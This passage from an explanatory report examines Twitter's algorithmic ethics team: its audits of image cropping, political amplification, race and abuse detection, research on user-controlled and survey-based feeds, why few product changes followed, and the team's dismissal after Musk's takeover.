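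| Show the whole picture, with padding if necessary | The user, by choosing what to upload | Very tall or wide pictures may become too small to read |

Random selection and averaging would make the software less likely to favor the same people every time, but users would still have no say. Letting users choose a point would give them full control, but many may not want to do this for every photograph. Yee and colleagues also suggested a compromise in which the software would crop automatically but ask the user to confirm when the highest-scoring points were far apart. They recommended testing the alternatives with users, especially people from marginalized groups.

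Twitter chose to show photographs of standard proportions in full. This gave users control without adding any settings, because the preview matched what they had uploaded.

### Giving users control over ranking

The closest equivalent for the timeline is a chronological feed, which Twitter's users had been able to choose instead of the ranked one since 2016, according to the UN guide. The choice is crude because a reader who dislikes one thing about the ranking has to give up all of it.

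Jack Dorsey, Twitter's chief executive until November 2021, imagined an "app store" where people could choose among many ranking algorithms. Williams, META's product lead, doubted that Twitter could go straight to such a marketplace. She told Platformer that she would prefer to keep Twitter's algorithm and let users adjust the signals it used. Users could, for example, say how sensitive they were to profanity and which words they did not want to see.

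Dorsey's plan would let users choose an algorithm with a different goal, such as showing them fewer posts or more local news. But somebody would have to check all these algorithms for harm, and Newton pointed out that ranking even one feed responsibly was difficult. Williams's plan would leave META with a single system to audit, but Twitter would still decide that system's goal.

Neither plan became a general feature of Twitter before the company cut META. Other platforms have since tried similar ideas. Bluesky, which began as a Twitter project, has introduced AI-assisted tools for building personalized feeds (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*). Instagram lets users edit the topics behind their recommendations, which is closer to what Williams wanted.

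X has begun using its language model, Grok, in its recommendations. It also reportedly ranks the Following feed, which shows posts from accounts the user follows and used to be chronological. Users who choose that feed control whose posts are in it, but would need a separate setting to see the newest ones first.

Controls can also have effects that users did not ask for. Pagan and colleagues had three language models recommend posts from a set of 10,000 written by 1,000 people whose demographics were known. The models were given only the text of the posts. When told to pick popular or engaging posts, they favored men and women about equally. When told to pick controversial ones, men's share of the recommendations was 11.5 percentage points higher than their share of the posts the models passed over. Someone who asked such a system for controversial posts would probably see more posts by men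 without knowing it.

### What users say they want

The case for algorithmic choice rests partly on the idea that people's clicks are a poor guide to what they want to see. Milli and colleagues tested this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see similar ones.

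The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how widely the ratings varied in the chronological feed.

| Rating | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
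| Reader's opinion of those opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see similar tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see similar tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Users liked the ranked feed slightly better overall, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. This supports Williams's view that Twitter should ask people what they want, at least for political tweets.

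The researchers then simulated a feed based on the participants' answers. They gave each tweet one point if the user wanted to see more like it, none if the user was indifferent and minus one if the user did not, and selected the ten highest-scoring tweets. The resulting feed was less angry than the engagement-based one. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the user's own side fell, while hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. Giving people what they ask for may therefore make a feed more pleasant but also more one-sided.

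A small change to the method largely avoided this. When several tweets had the same score, the researchers chose those less hostile to the reader's opponents instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Users had not requested this rule, though, so designers still make some of the decisions even when a feed is based on users' preferences.

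The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had selected about half of them. A platform could draw on far more, including civil posts from the other side. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter's users as a whole, and the study did not follow them over time.

A company might hesitate to adopt such a feed even if it worked. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the service with engagement ranking, and social media companies earn most of their money from advertising. Survey answers are also much scarcer than clicks, so it is harder to train a model on them. But Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of experts on seven major platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can make users more likely to stay.

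## Did the findings change Twitter's products, and what stood in the way?

Only one of the four audits is clearly linked to a product change. Twitter stopped using its saliency model to crop most photographs, although it had decided to rely less on the model before it published the audit. There is no public record of a product change following the audits of political ranking, race or abuse detection.

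### Image cropping

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 18, 2020 | Colin Madland's post leads other users to test the cropping |
| October 1, 2020 | Twitter pledges to rely less on machine learning for cropping |
| March 10, 2021 | Twitter starts a trial of uncropped photographs with a small group of mobile users |
| May 5, 2021 | All mobile users get uncropped photographs |
| May 19, 2021 | Twitter publishes the audit |
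| July 30 to August 6, 2021 | Contestants examine the model in the bias bounty |
| September 2021 | Twitter still describes the model's removal as "a work in progress" |
| November 10, 2021 | Twitter stops cropping photographs on its website |

Public complaints probably prompted the October pledge. Twitter had already apologized and accepted that it had not tested enough before launch, according to The Irish Times' *Twitter apologises for its 'racist' image cropping algorithm*. When it made the pledge, Twitter still maintained that its analyses had shown no racial or gender bias, but said it was changing course because of the potential for harm. It adopted the principle that a photo should look the same in a published tweet as it did while the user was composing the tweet.

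Twitter's designers also had their own reasons to stop cropping photos. Dantley Davis, the head of design, announced the March trial and said that Twitter was "getting out of the business of cropping most photos", according to PetaPixel's *Twitter is Testing Full-Size Images in Feeds on iOS and Android* (2021). When someone reminded him that a similar design had failed five years earlier because low-value images filled the feed, Davis replied that a lot had changed. Twitter was also testing 4K uploads that month, according to Engadget's *Twitter is rolling out full-size image previews on mobile today* (2021). Uncropped photos were therefore part of a broader attempt to improve how images looked, and might have arrived without the controversy.

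Twitter pledged the change more than seven months before the audit and released it on mobile two weeks before it. Gizmodo credited META with the change, writing that Twitter stopped using the algorithm after the team found evidence of racial bias. But Yee and colleagues themselves wrote that Twitter had committed to changing the product after users raised concerns.

The audit could still have influenced the decision from inside the company. The investigation took four months, according to Tech Brew, and Twitter was already doing further analysis when it made its pledge. The researchers may therefore have had their main results before the March trial. In October 2021 Twitter said the findings had "informed" changes to the product but did not explain how.

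The audit's most distinctive contribution was probably its argument about the remedy. In October 2020 Twitter had promised only to reduce its reliance on the model and explore other options. Yee and colleagues argued that correcting the model's unequal treatment would not be enough, because even a perfectly balanced model should not decide how people appear. Twitter publicly adopted this reasoning in May 2021, which would have made it awkward to bring back a corrected version later. The audit also found evidence of bias, after Twitter had earlier said it found none.

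The bounty's influence is harder to establish. In Platformer, Newton linked the end of cropping to the discovery that the algorithm favored people who were young, white and beautiful, a finding that came largely from the bounty. Twitter extended the change to its website three months after the contest, but it had said in May that it was working on further improvements, so it probably would have done this without the bounty.

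Twitter continued to crop some images. In the March trial, it cropped very wide or tall photographs around the center, which does not require a saliency model. After the November change, it still cropped the images that accompany article links and those in tweets embedded on other websites, according to Engadget's *Twitter has stopped cropping image previews on the web, too* (2021).

### Political ranking

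Twitter announced no change to ranking when it published the political audit in October 2021. It said it needed to find the cause before deciding "what, if any, changes" were required. According to SiliconANGLE's *Twitter research reveals its algorithm prefers right-leaning content* (2021), Chowdhury tweeted that the next step was to learn whether the pattern came from an unintended bias in the model, from how people used Twitter, or from both.

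Twitter considered amplification a problem if it resulted from how the algorithm was built rather than how people interacted with it. But the two are difficult to separate in a system that ranks tweets by predicted engagement. The Washington Post's *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021) offered evidence that conservative politicians were "ratioed" more often, meaning that their tweets drew far more replies than likes, usually because people were criticizing them. If Twitter designed the algorithm to count replies in a tweet's favor, mocking a politician can spread the politician's message, and both the design and the users' behavior contribute to the amplification.

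The right response would depend on the cause. If a model had mistakenly learned to favor one party, engineers could try to correct it. If hostile replies were responsible, Twitter could give replies less weight, but this would also reduce the reach of friendly conversations unrelated to politics. If right-wing politicians simply wrote tweets that more people wanted to discuss, Twitter might have to treat politicians differently by party to equalize their reach. Newton saw no obvious fix in that case. Chowdhury told him that nobody wanted Twitter to engage in "social engineering of people's voices", though she also wanted to avoid unfair political bias.

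This uncertainty justified some delay, but Twitter could still have tested different ranking weights on small groups of users and measured each party's amplification, much as it had in the audit. Such a test might have found a better design without fully explaining the old one. It might also have shown that the better design reduced the time people spent on Twitter, which would have made the decision harder for executives.

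There is no record that Twitter published the root-cause analysis or changed its ranking because of the audit. The team may still have been working on the problem when its members lost their jobs a year later. Fortune (2023) reports that former employees told Wired the team had been doing "important new research on political bias".

### Race and abuse detection

The race audit gave Twitter little to act on. The differences between counties were small, and Belli and colleagues questioned whether every county should have the same share of highly visible users. Cities may have more events that people want to tweet about, and some groups use Twitter for conversations they do not want a wide audience to see. Belli and colleagues mentioned no product change in their paper, which appeared in the same month Musk cut the team.

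The audit of abuse detection came closer to producing a finished product. Yee and colleagues retrained the model and judged the new version better, although the gains in fairness were minimal. Adopting it would have taken little computing, since Twitter already retrained the model regularly and each run took less than six hours on two graphics processors. A replacement could have affected three features, because Twitter used the model's scores to filter recommendations, help rank replies and ask people to reconsider potentially harmful tweets before posting them.

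The paper does not mention whether Twitter adopted the new version. The company may have done so without announcing it, and META may have persuaded other teams to fix models that it never wrote about, so the public record could understate the team's influence. But outsiders cannot credit Twitter with changes they cannot check, and META had promised openness partly so that they could hold the company accountable.

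### Executive support and commercial pressure

META needed senior executives' support even to hold a bounty contest about a model that Twitter was retiring. After Agrawal approved the contest, Chowdhury and Williams met Dorsey, who endorsed the idea in a tweet. They still had to find a budget and deal with the legal, information security and marketing teams. The participation agreement had to let people anywhere enter, HackerOne needed a workable contract, and the publicity had to distinguish the contest from Twitter's security bounties. Williams told Tech Brew that reminding people of Agrawal's support helped remove bottlenecks.

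Teams with a product to launch had different priorities. In 2021 Twitter's product chief, Kayvon Beykpour, said the company's top priority was Spaces, a live audio feature meant to compete with the app Clubhouse. Twitter planned to wait until three months after the launch to hold a "red team" exercise, in which staff look for ways that people could abuse a product, and then canceled it. White nationalists and terrorists used Spaces, according to Platformer's *How a Twitter plan to counter extremism fell apart*. Twitter finally held the exercise in January 2022. META's plan to assess models before launch would probably have met similar pressure whenever a review threatened to delay an important product.

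Publishing unflattering results also brought bad press. *Twitter's racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find* (Collier, 2021), an NBC article, reported on problems that outsiders had found at Twitter's invitation. After the political audit, the Guardian wrote that Twitter had "admitted" amplifying the right. A company that never looks for such problems, or doesn't disclose them, avoids these headlines, so executives who judge a research team by its press coverage have a reason to stop it from publishing.

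Newton thought the work would make Twitter stronger and more valuable in the long run, but he also thought any executive or board member could easily argue against it. He cautioned against overstating the company's bravery, because nothing it had published was likely to bring a full congressional investigation, and its findings were less likely to cause a global scandal than those of Google or Facebook, which were much larger.

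The cropping audit fits his description well, because Twitter was already giving up the feature. The political audit concerned the company's main product and was riskier, but Twitter could still publish it without committing to a change that might reduce engagement.

Twitter still did more than its rivals. Tech Brew pointed out that Google had dismissed the leaders of its AI ethics team and Facebook had shut down research into whether its News Feed polarized people. No US law required Twitter to publish its audits or open its cropping model to a contest. It deserves credit for giving the public evidence that its competitors withheld, but that does not make up for the changes to ranking that it didn't make.

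### The end of the team

Newton had also warned that teams like META were fragile. Within weeks, Agrawal, one of the team's main supporters, replaced Dorsey as chief executive. But other parts of Twitter were unsettled. Twitter fired Davis, who had announced the cropping trial, while his researchers were on a team-building trip, according to an article republished by the Social Science Research Council (2022). The turmoil in Twitter's research organization peaked in April 2022, when Musk signed a deal to buy the company.

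META's staff expected Elon Musk to cut the team and hurried to publish their unfinished work. "We knew the runway would shut down when the Elon jumbo jet landed," one of them told Wired, as quoted in Business Insider's *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers* (2023). About three weeks before the takeover, they posted a study of bias in moderation on an open-access site instead of waiting for peer review. Several papers on misinformation and algorithms followed around the time of the takeover. This preserved research that might otherwise have disappeared, but the people who would have pressed Twitter to use it still lost their jobs.

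Musk completed the purchase on October 27, 2022 and immediately fired Agrawal. On the evening of November 3, Twitter emailed employees that layoffs were coming, and Chowdhury posted a screenshot indicating that she could no longer open her work email. On November 4, Kristian Lum, a META researcher, wrote that the company had let go "the entire META team minus one". Twitter fired much of its full-time workforce that day, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2022). META's last member quit later that month.

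Cost cutting was part of the reason for the META layoffs, since Musk reportedly planned to dismiss about half of Twitter's 7,500 employees. But META lost almost all its staff, and Twitter eliminated its human rights team too. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center quoted Chowdhury as saying that people mistook the work of ethics teams for part of a "woke liberal agenda". Twitter did not answer Gizmodo's questions, so it is unclear how far such views influenced the decision. Fortune reported that other technology companies were also cutting AI ethics teams to save money, so META might have shrunk under a different owner.

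Amnesty International USA (2022) criticized the layoffs, and the United Nations' human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote to Musk about the importance of research into social media. Neither could make Twitter restore the teams. In December Twitter's new head of trust and safety said the company would rely more on AI to identify harmful content, although META had just documented mistakes in this kind of system.

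### Published code and legal access to data

CSMaP noted that Musk had appeared to favor more transparency when he announced his plan to buy Twitter. On March 31, 2023, the company published much of the code behind its recommendations. The accompanying documentation showed that the ranking system gave a predicted reply 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, which the political audit had not revealed. This made it more plausible that hostile replies could spread a politician's tweets, although the weights may have been different in 2020.

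Twitter published code but left out the trained models and training data, so outsiders could not run the full system or measure whose tweets it favored. They also could not confirm that Twitter was using the published code. The political audit measured the effect of ranking on real users but could not explain it. A proper root-cause analysis would need both measurements of that effect and information about how the system worked.

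Twitter was also making it harder for academics to collect data. They had long relied on free access, but the company began offering packages that started at $42,000 a month for 50 million tweets, according to Techdirt's *It's One API, Michael. What Could It Cost? $42,000 Per Month?*. The largest package cost $210,000 a month. The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) described researchers struggling to replace what they had lost. In January 2026 X published the code for a newer ranking system based on the technology behind Grok. This system learns more of its behavior from data and has fewer hand-written rules, so outsiders can predict less of what it will do from the code alone.

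CSMaP argued that without a legal requirement, researchers' access would continue to depend on the whims of the platforms. The European Union created one in its Digital Services Act. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request unpublished data from very large platforms to study serious risks to the public in the EU. A platform can object, for example to protect trade secrets, but a national regulator decides.

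The Act also entitles researchers to publicly accessible data on these platforms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing this kind of access. The Commission had opened the case two years earlier, so even a legal right may not get researchers data quickly. Researchers using this right do not have to work for the platform or rely on its executives' goodwill, but they lack META's opportunity to test changes on the live product and work with the engineers who could adopt them.
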